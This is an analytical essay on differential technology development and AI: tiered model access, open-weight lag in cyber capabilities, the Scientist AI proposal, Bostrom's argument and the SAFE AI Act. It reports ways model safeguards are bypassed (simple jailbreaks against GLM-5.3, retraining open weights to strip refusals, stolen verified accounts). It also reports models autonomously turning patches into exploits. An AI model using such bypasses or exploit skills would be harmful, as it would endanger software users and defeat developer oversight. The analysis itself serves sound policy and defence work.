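On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released an upgraded model, again in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), both forms use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

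As with the airbag, the safeguards' category depends on what counts as the technology. The June system redirected queries without changing Fable 5's parameters, so it was a defensive technology relative to the parameters alone. Relative to the whole product, the safeguards are a safety technology, which is the more useful reading here too. They do nothing about models from companies that choose not to have safeguards.

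Mythos fits no single category. A company can use it defensively to repair software, but a thief with the same access could use it to attack. The release gives different people access at different times. Sandbrink and colleagues wrote about the timing of technologies, not of access to them, but staggering access serves the same purpose because defenders can make repairs before attackers have an equally good tool.

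The two parts of the release also make up for each other's weaknesses. A safeguard strict enough to stop attackers will also stop many defenders, who ask similar questions about the same flaws. Verified access lets those defenders bypass the safeguard, but requires checking who they are. An attacker who passes the check or steals a verified user's password can bypass the safeguard too.

This arrangement probably suits cybersecurity better than biology. A software company can often fix a flaw soon after learning of it. A vaccine needs trials and factories, so a few months of privileged access to an AI model would achieve much less. In August, Anthropic still restricted some topics that vaccine researchers need, which makes verification more important for them.

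### Repairing software before attackers catch up

Anthropic had first tried giving defenders a head start in April 2026, with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to attack a computer. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

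This is fairly pure defensive technology, although it depends on maintainers fixing the software and then on users installing the update. The 10,000 vulnerabilities are flaws that have been found, and finding them is only the first step towards making anyone safer.

In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced a competing open-weight model, GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which was higher than Fable 5's score. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it delayed publishing the parameters for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. This is also differential technology development, though on a much smaller scale than Anthropic's programme.

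Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in showing that its caution was worthwhile. Their result covers only simple attacks, so it doesn't show that Claude's safeguards would withstand a determined expert. The exact bypass rate matters little for an open-weight model like GLM-5.3, since people can retrain it to remove its refusals.

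Developers usually publish a security fix before it has reached every user, and until it does, the fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, without human help, the model built webpages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers, from the research group Epoch AI, ran the experiment offline. They could not repeat it with Google's Chrome browser, though they think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed. Similar delays affect phones and the software inside internet routers.

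The experiment gives defenders a strong reason to fix old flaws before a capable open-weight model is released. Until then, relatively few people can turn a published fix into an attack. Afterwards, each published fix starts a race between attackers and users who haven't installed it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The defenders' head start depends largely on how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. AISI calls this lag a preparation time for defenders. An attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards has to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, so the safeguards delay the attacker by roughly the length of the lag.

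In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, based on an index that combines the results of several security tests (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores in the table below and warn that some come from only a few tests.

| Model | Type | Date given | Score |
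|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 165 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | August 2026 (announced) | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Leading in October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between the leading closed models of March and April, which were six to seven months old when Epoch AI made the comparison in October. The lag is only about four to six months if measured from the release of those closed models to the end of August, when Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's parameters. The shorter figure is more useful to defenders because it measures how long they had before a comparable tool became available to everybody. The longer figure grows every month until a better open-weight model appears.

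AISI measured the lag between release dates for an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It gave the models 70 tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in the attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

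AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because there were fewer simulations than tasks and a model could get stuck for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. Both results still suggest that the lag is shrinking, since AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

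Lag estimates for other abilities can't replace estimates for biological misuse, where the lag could be shorter or longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026, but about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results.

### What a few months can achieve

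Suppose defenders get access to a new closed model on the day it is ready and need two months to find the important flaws and write fixes. After that, half of the remaining vulnerable computers install the fixes every *k* months. If an equally capable open-weight model arrives after a lag of *L* months, the share of computers still vulnerable on that day is 2 to the power of −(*L* − 2)/*k*, so a longer lag leaves fewer computers vulnerable.

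| Time for half the remaining computers to install the fix | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25% | 3% |
| 2 months | 50% | 18% |
| 6 months | 79% | 56% |

An extra three months of lag nearly eliminates the exposure where fixes spread quickly, but where they spread slowly, most computers are still vulnerable after seven months. Faster updates can also replace a longer lag. With a lag of four months, cutting the halving time from six months to two reduces the vulnerable share from 79% to 50%, a bigger improvement than lengthening the lag to seven months. Z.ai's two-week delay would have ended before the first fix was ready, although its partners could have used the time to look for the most urgent flaws.

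The example assumes that the closed model's safeguards hold and that nobody steals its parameters. If attackers find a reliable way past the safeguards after one month, the head start lasts one month, regardless of what open-weight developers do. The example also assumes that defenders get access immediately and use it. A hospital that runs old software and employs no security specialists gets little from Project Glasswing unless its suppliers fix its software and somebody installs the updates.

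Another assumption is that models with similar test scores are similarly dangerous. AISI's simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a high score may overstate what a model could do to a well-run company. Models with similar scores can also differ in price. AISI estimates that a long attack on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model. An attacker may therefore be able to afford more attempts with an open-weight model than with the closed model it has caught up with.

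A head start of several months can be enough to protect many computers if fixes spread fast. In June 2026, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had made restrictions on closed ones pointless. He noted that the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren is right that restrictions cannot keep the capability away from attackers permanently, but later measurements still found a lag of several months.

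Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, questions the size of the danger instead. He had recently argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been an open-weight model from the start, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. Then so many critical vulnerabilities came to light in October that people began to call it "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the right webpage.

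The October disclosures are ambiguous evidence because the alarming count includes flaws that defenders found and reported, which are successes for defence. Lambert cites reports that the specialists who respond to attacks are under strain, and he considers this a sign that the system is working. If he is right that open-weight models speed up an existing problem without creating a catastrophe, delaying them would do less good than many people thought in April. The case for faster repair would barely change, because repair also protects against ordinary criminals.

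Safeguards on a closed model also lose their value once an open-weight model can do the same things. They then mostly inconvenience honest users, and the developer could reasonably relax them. New models need safeguards because they can do more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network had stronger security than the earlier one and, unlike it, no deliberately planted way in. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. If open-weight models keep following four to seven months behind, one with similar abilities could be available in the first half of 2027. AISI cautions that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will match the largest recent jumps.

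### Replacing agents with systems that do not act

A substitute that reduces the risk of AI itself acting harmfully has to offer the benefits of an AI agent, a system that pursues goals by taking actions, without that danger. The simplest such substitute is a narrow tool. AlphaFold, for example, only predicts the shapes of proteins, so a biologist who uses it need not worry that it will deceive anyone. Narrow tools are less convincing substitutes when the risk is misuse, because a tool for designing biological molecules could still help somebody design a dangerous one.

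In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a much more general substitute, a "Scientist AI" that has high intelligence but no goals. They argue that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence with goals and the ability to act. One part of the Scientist AI, the world model, produces theories that could explain what people have observed. The other uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability.

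The system would not rely only on the theory it considers most likely. It would give each theory *T* a weight based on the data *D*, and average the theories' predictions:

P(answer | question, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) × P(answer | question, *T*).

Suppose a laboratory accepts experiments with up to a 1% chance of serious harm. For one experiment, a theory with a weight of 90% puts the chance at 0.1%, while a rival theory with a weight of 10% puts it at 20%. The weighted average is about 2.1%. The laboratory would approve the experiment if it used only the leading theory, but reject it if it used the average. Averaging is cautious here because it includes an unlikely theory that predicts a high risk, but it doesn't protect against a danger that none of the theories include.

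In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea, with about $30 million in donations. The companies that build agents have much larger budgets, so the substitute is likely to arrive later than the technology it is meant to replace.

One objection is that users will prefer agents. Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay that systems which only give advice will lose to systems that act, partly because having a person carry out every step is slow and expensive. Recent products support his argument. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with examples such as software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have completed, and a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. A Scientist AI could answer questions about either project, but people would still have to do the work.

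Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using large language models almost as often as specialized tools such as AlphaFold. This suggests that people who have a good narrow tool will still want a general one. It doesn't show that general models are replacing narrow tools, because much of this use is for writing, coding and reading the literature, which AlphaFold could never do.

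By the earlier calculation, a much safer substitute can be useful without winning most of the market. But agents are not equally dangerous. If 90% of customers switched to a Scientist AI, but the other 10% used the most capable agents and accounted for 95% of the risk, the total risk would fall by at most 5%. The customers with the most dangerous agents, such as companies that use AI to develop better AI, may have the least reason to switch.

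Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. This answers much of the objection, because people could keep their agents. In this role the Scientist AI is a safety technology, because it modifies agents rather than replacing them, and it protects people only from agents whose developers or users choose to install it.

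## How the guidance for AI differs from the original version

Bengio and his colleagues designed the Scientist AI because they consider superintelligent agents too dangerous to build. In 2002, Bostrom recognised that an intellect far more capable than any human's would be dangerous, but he still listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early. Sandbrink and his co-authors mention AI only as a source of risk in all three abstracts of their 2022 proposal.

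### Five points of comparison

| | Original version, 2002 | 2022 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk counts | Mainly existential risk | Risks to society, including catastrophic ones (2022); specific risks (2023 and 2024) |
| Who should act | "We", with a special role for countries "we identify as responsible" | Governments, philanthropic funders and companies |
| What to slow | Dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons | Risk-increasing technologies, by delaying them (2022) or by delaying or halting them (2023 and 2024) |
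| What to speed up | Beneficial technologies, especially protective ones, with superintelligence among them | Safety, defensive and substitute technologies |
| How to judge success | No explicit test, but presumably humanity's chance of survival | Whether the chosen risk falls across the technology portfolio |

Some of these differences are mostly in wording. Bostrom wrote of trying to "retard" dangerous technologies, which means delaying them, and both versions favour technologies that reduce the danger from other technologies. Bostrom also acknowledged that how much people can influence depends on how they define "we". The later version specifies this by listing governments, funders and companies, but its advice is the same.

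The choice of risk is a more important difference. A bank that wants to stop criminals from using AI to imitate its customers' voices could follow risk-sensitive innovation exactly as Sandbrink and colleagues summarize it in their 2024 abstract. By the standard of the original version, the bank would achieve almost nothing, because fraud does not threaten humanity's survival. More worryingly, a programme could succeed by the test in the 2024 abstract if it reduced one specific risk from AI, even while the total danger from AI grew.

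Both versions assume that the solution to problems caused by technology is more technology, an assumption Nielsen finds in Bostrom's passage. He thinks this shifts power towards people who are comfortable with technology, and that supporters of the idea rarely examine that shift in power. This is easy to see in AI, where the companies that create much of the risk also employ many of the people best able to reduce it.

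### Bostrom's case for getting superintelligence early

The sharpest contrast between the versions is over superintelligence itself. Bostrom's argument has four premises, the second of which he leaves unstated:

1. Humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever it develops first.
2. Waiting does not make those dangers much smaller.
3. Superintelligence would reduce other risks, because it could advise on policy and speed up work on defences.
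4. Getting the other technologies first would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence.

If all four premises are true, every year without superintelligence prolongs exposure to other risks and brings no benefit. Bostrom allowed one main exception, to the fourth premise. If the safest route to superintelligence is uploading (copying a human mind into a computer), advanced nanotechnology should perhaps come first because it would make uploading much easier.

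Bostrom later generalized the first premise. Sandberg's chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, discusses this version as the "technology completion conjecture", which holds that humanity will eventually acquire every important technological capability unless research effectively stops. Sandberg predicts from it that somebody will sooner or later develop deadly technologies that are cheap and easy to hide, whatever bans exist. This makes the third premise more important, because it means the other risks will not go away while people wait.

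The unstated premise carries most of the weight. Suppose that other technologies have a yearly chance *m* of causing a catastrophe until superintelligence arrives, and none afterwards. Let *q* be the chance that superintelligence itself causes a catastrophe when it arrives. If *q* never changes, the best time for it to arrive is now, however small *m* is. But if safety research lowers *q* to *q*′ over the next year, waiting that year is worthwhile whenever

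*q* − *q*′ > *m* × (1 − *q*′).

The left side is the gain from another year of research, and the right side is the loss from another year of exposure. The table uses invented figures, with *q* starting at 10% and falling by a twentieth of its current value each year.

| Yearly risk from other technologies | Best time to wait | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 years | 5.0% |
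| 0.2% | 19 years | 7.4% |
| 0.4% | 6 years | 9.6% |
| 0.6% | None | 10.0% |

Modest changes in the background risk therefore reduce the best wait from three decades to zero. Specialists in the forecasting tournament that Clancy used put the yearly extinction risk from engineered pandemics at about 0.023%. If that were the only other risk, the best wait in this example would be about 60 years. Few people would trust a forecast of steady progress in safety research over such a long period, and the calculation ignores everything else that people would lose by waiting. But it shows that the case for early superintelligence depends on the size of the other risks and on how fast safety research reduces the risk from superintelligence, and nobody knows either quantity well.

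Nielsen objects to the third premise. Bostrom expected superintelligence to shorten the time between dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it. Nielsen says this is "not obvious at all", because superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped offence more than defence.

Whether Nielsen is right depends on how superintelligence helps. Suppose that without it, nanotechnological weapons would arrive in year 10 and adequate defences in year 20, and that superintelligence arrives in year 5. If it makes all the remaining work four times as fast, the gap between weapons and defences shrinks from ten years to two and a half. Even if it speeds up the weapons eightfold and the defences only twofold, the gap still falls to about 6.9 years. The dangerous period can therefore shorten even when weapons get more help than defences. But superintelligence might also make the weapons worse.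 If the yearly chance of disaster during the gap doubled from 2% to 4%, the total chance over 6.9 years would be 24.5%, compared with 18.3% over the original ten. Nielsen's objection is strongest in that case, or where no good defence is possible.

Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence differential technology development. He wonders whether the label just depends on which danger people are discussing most. In 2002, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI, and by 2024 this had reversed. He still takes Bostrom's view seriously, finding it at least plausible that developing superintelligence and using it for protection will prove essential, a prospect he calls unsettling.

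Sandberg restates the argument but applies it to a *safe* superintelligence. This qualification largely reverses the advice about timing, because someone has to make the system safe before its early arrival is desirable. He also doubts how much even a superintelligence could handle, observing that humans are superintelligent compared with most animals but are often surprised by their own inventions. None of the three abstracts addresses whether superintelligence should come early.

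### What a method for one risk can say about AI

The two later versions of the proposal ask people to start from a specific risk. For AI, this can lead two offices to give opposite advice even though both apply the method properly. Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year would raise the chance of a biological catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points and lower the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 0.5 points. An office responsible for biosecurity should then want superintelligence sooner, while an office responsible for AI safety should want it later.

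Together, the two effects favour delay by about 0.3 points. The original version allows this sum, at least in principle, because existential risks all lead to the same kind of loss. The later versions have no common unit for weighing a reduction in fraud against an increase in the risk of extinction. The 2023 revision of *Differential technology development* leaves such comparisons to a broader assessment but doesn't explain how to carry it out. The original version therefore gives more guidance than its successors on whether AI as a whole should come sooner or later, but that guidance relies on poor estimates.

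People can disagree about how fast to develop AI because they are worried about different risks. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a paper by Sarah Kreps on the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before such a system arrives, when rival states are more likely to miscalculate. Faster development would shorten that period. Another paper in the collection is titled "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster". Anyone worried about war through miscalculation has a reason to speed AI up, while anyone worried about a badly tested system has a reason to slow it down. Like Bostrom, Kreps treats a long wait as dangerous, but the danger she has in mind comes from the race itself.

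Sandberg's warning about general-purpose technologies, which have many uses throughout the economy, is a more general reason for doubt, because AI seems to be one. Dafoe (2022), an overview of the field's theory, devotes a section to AI as a general-purpose technology. Yet Dafoe and Sandberg are both named on abstracts that recommend the approach for AI. The warning and the recommendation are compatible if the recommendation covers only particular pieces of AI work, such as alignment research, which Sandberg considers a very clear case. The approach is much harder to defend as a way of deciding how fast AI in general should advance.

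### Whether the climate analogy survives

In their 2024 abstract, Sandbrink and colleagues discuss low-emission energy and then claim that a similar approach can address risks from AI. The comparison may not hold if AI is a general-purpose technology and solar power is not.

One reply is that electricity is also a general-purpose technology. It powers both hospitals and weapons factories, and nobody could calculate whether all its uses together have made the world safer. Climate policy does not require that calculation, because governments only have to choose between ways of generating electricity. They could likewise choose between ways of building AI without deciding whether AI is good on balance.

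Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies differential technology development to proposals for an international AI project. The author distinguishes capabilities that pose major risks, such as superintelligent agents with wide powers in the real world, from helpful ones, and wants the project to speed up the helpful ones in particular. This doesn't require deciding whether AI as a whole is good or bad, much as a government can subsidize solar panels without judging electricity as a whole.

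The reply works less well for AI than for energy, partly because much of the harm from AI depends on what people do with its answers. Most of the climate damage from a coal plant happens when the plant generates power, so a household that switches to solar power avoids that damage however it uses the electricity. Switching to a differently built AI system does not remove the harm from misuse if the new system gives a criminal the same answers.

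Energy technologies are also easier to separate than AI capabilities. Subsidizing solar panels does very little to improve coal plants. In AI, the same training often improves many abilities, including dangerous ones, so speeding up a protective capability may do little to change its timing relative to a dangerous one.

Finally, energy analysts can measure progress in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Solar power has many side effects, as *The low‐carbon risk society* shows with its twelve trade-offs, but most are small compared with the harm from coal. An AI project's side effects may be at least as large as its main effect.

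The analogy with climate policy therefore holds where the danger comes from the AI system itself and a safer design can do the same job. It also gives some support for funding defences, but almost none for a view about the pace of AI as a whole, because climate policy never had to slow down or speed up electricity in general.

### Funding alignment research

Both versions recommend funding alignment research. It fits Bostrom's emphasis on technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and it is a safety technology under the 2022 proposal. Nielsen also counts successful alignment work as an example of differential technology development.

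The two versions can still lead to different funding choices. Suppose one project would bring a reliable alignment method forward by two years and change nothing else. A second would bring the method forward by three years but also bring superintelligence forward by one. Both change the relative timing by two years, so a funder concerned only with the risk from AI has no reason to prefer either. Under Bostrom's 2002 argument, the second project is better because the world would get help with its other risks a year sooner.

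Nielsen and many others have argued that some alignment research has already sped up AI, and that the effect may have been harmful. He accepts the companies' argument that they need to build better systems to make progress on alignment as researchers usually define it. But he expects the same work to lead to much more capable systems that are not aligned, because a small team can often outperform the leading systems of a few years earlier.

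The versions also set different standards for success. A company that aligns its own product reduces a specific risk from that product, which meets the standard in the 2024 abstract. Under the original version, the company has achieved much less, because a single unaligned superintelligence elsewhere could still be fatal. Aligning one AI system does nothing to make an enemy's system respect human values, which Nielsen calls the "stability problem."

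### Early access for defenders

The head start that Anthropic gave defenders with Claude Mythos Preview fits both versions. It made repairs happen earlier relative to attacks, and Bostrom had likewise wanted defences in place first for nanotechnology.

The versions differ on who should get access to a model that finds software flaws. Such a model helps both attackers and defenders, so it would count as neutral under Bostrom's rule, except when responsible countries have it, because it then adds to their lead over potential enemies. By that reasoning, Anthropic would have a good reason to give access to the intelligence services of friendly governments, even if they kept the flaws secret and used them for spying. Under the later versions, a small company that maintains the software in hospital equipment would deserve access first, because an intelligence service that keeps flaws secret does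 nothing to reduce the risk of intrusion.

The original and later versions also differ on how much repairing ordinary software is worth. Such repairs prevent theft and disruption but rarely affect humanity's survival. A strict follower of the original version would probably spend the money on something else, or limit the programme to systems such as nuclear command and biological laboratories. The later versions fully count reductions in less extreme harm, which makes them much easier for a company or ministry to act on.

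### A narrow tool in place of an agent

Bostrom's definition does not treat safer substitutes as a separate category, although they could count as beneficial technologies. The 2022 proposal explicitly includes them. Under that proposal, a research agency about to fund an autonomous AI scientist would first ask whether a system that only makes predictions could do the same work with less risk.

Whether the substitute fits the original version depends on how narrow the substitute is. Bostrom valued superintelligence because it could reduce a broad range of threats. A tool that predicts the shapes of proteins helps with only a few of them, so building it instead of a general system would give up most of that benefit. A broad system without goals, like the Scientist AI, could keep more of it. Bostrom's first example of a benefit was advice on policy, which a system can give without taking any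 action itself. If such a system could also do enough research to speed up defences, it would provide much of the benefit in his third premise while reducing the danger in his first.

The system would then be worth building under both versions, but the measure of its success would differ. Under the 2022 proposal, it has to replace agents that people would otherwise have used. For Bostrom's purpose, it could be valuable without replacing any agents, as long as it helped to reduce other risks.

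### Slowing frontier training

The two versions differ most on whether to slow frontier training, the training of the most capable models. Slowing it is an ordinary application of the 2022 proposal's advice to delay technologies that increase risk. By Bostrom's 2002 argument, however, a slowdown prolongs the world's exposure to all the dangers that superintelligence might have prevented.

Governments may have more control over the pace of AI than Bostrom's general doubts about bans suggest. He exempted technologies that need rare materials or large factories from those doubts, and frontier training now comes fairly close to that exemption because it needs huge numbers of advanced chips. Nielsen noted in 2024 that one company, ASML, had a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing the chips' circuits, and thought a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up. Since 2018,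 the United States has pressed ASML to restrict sales to China.

A proposal in the US Congress would use some of that control. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19. The sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

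*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one bill as the first to deal directly with the pace of AI. Under the bill, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing frontier models. It could also require them to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim et al. conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt a model.

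These powers closely match the verbs in the proposal's abstracts. A limit on growth delays a technology, which the authors already recommended in the 2022 preprint of *Differential technology development*. An emergency order halts one, an option they added in 2023. The draft is much harder to reconcile with Bostrom's passage, because a ban on fully automated research would restrict AI that improves AI, one of the likelier ways for superintelligence to arrive early, as he hoped it would.

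A limit on the growth of capabilities suits differential technology development better than a limit on inputs, because developers can still spend as much as they like on safety, so protection can catch up while capabilities advance more slowly. A cap on computing power would also slow safety experiments unless CAISI exempted them. A limit on capability growth might still slow some protective work, because researchers may need a powerful model to test a method of controlling one.

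A restriction in one country also has a limited effect on AI progress worldwide. Suppose that American developers lead the rest of the world by six months and the law halves their speed. Foreign developers would catch up after a year and then take the lead. The most capable AI in the world would be six months behind where it would have been without the law. Even a complete halt would cause no more than this six-month delay. The delay would be longer if foreign developers depended on copying American models, because they would slow down as well.

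Whether a six-month delay reduces the total chance of catastrophe depends on the risk from other technologies. With the invented figures from the table above, the delay lowers the total by about 0.16 percentage points if that risk is 0.2% a year, but raises it very slightly if the risk is 0.6% a year. A supporter of the 2022 proposal who considered only the risk from AI would see a gain in both cases.

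*Thinking Out Loud* quotes a warning from the 2023 revision that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one developer, or a few that coordinate, lead its progress. In the revision, international organisations are expected to have the most influence over technologies that affect the global balance of power. A US law can make American companies coordinate, but it can't bind the Chinese developers who trail them.

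Sandberg would probably put less weight on slowing AI than the abstracts do. In his chapter, he argues that speeding up protective technologies deserves more investigation than slowing dangerous ones, and that AI is so desirable that developing ways to make it safe is the most plausible way to avoid disaster. He also expects acceleration to be easier to sell politically, because people get excited about new funding and resist cuts. The politics of AI may be an exception. Hashim and colleagues report a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown. Some developers want limits too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal "speed limit" on using AI to build the next AI, and notes that the company already applies a version of it internally.

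As of December 4, 2026, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were seeking comments on the text from experts. Unless the current Congress passes the bill in its last weeks, the sponsors will have to introduce it in the new Congress, which begins in January with Democrats in control of both houses. Two rival bills would also let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

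The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, so they could match today's most capable models well before then.
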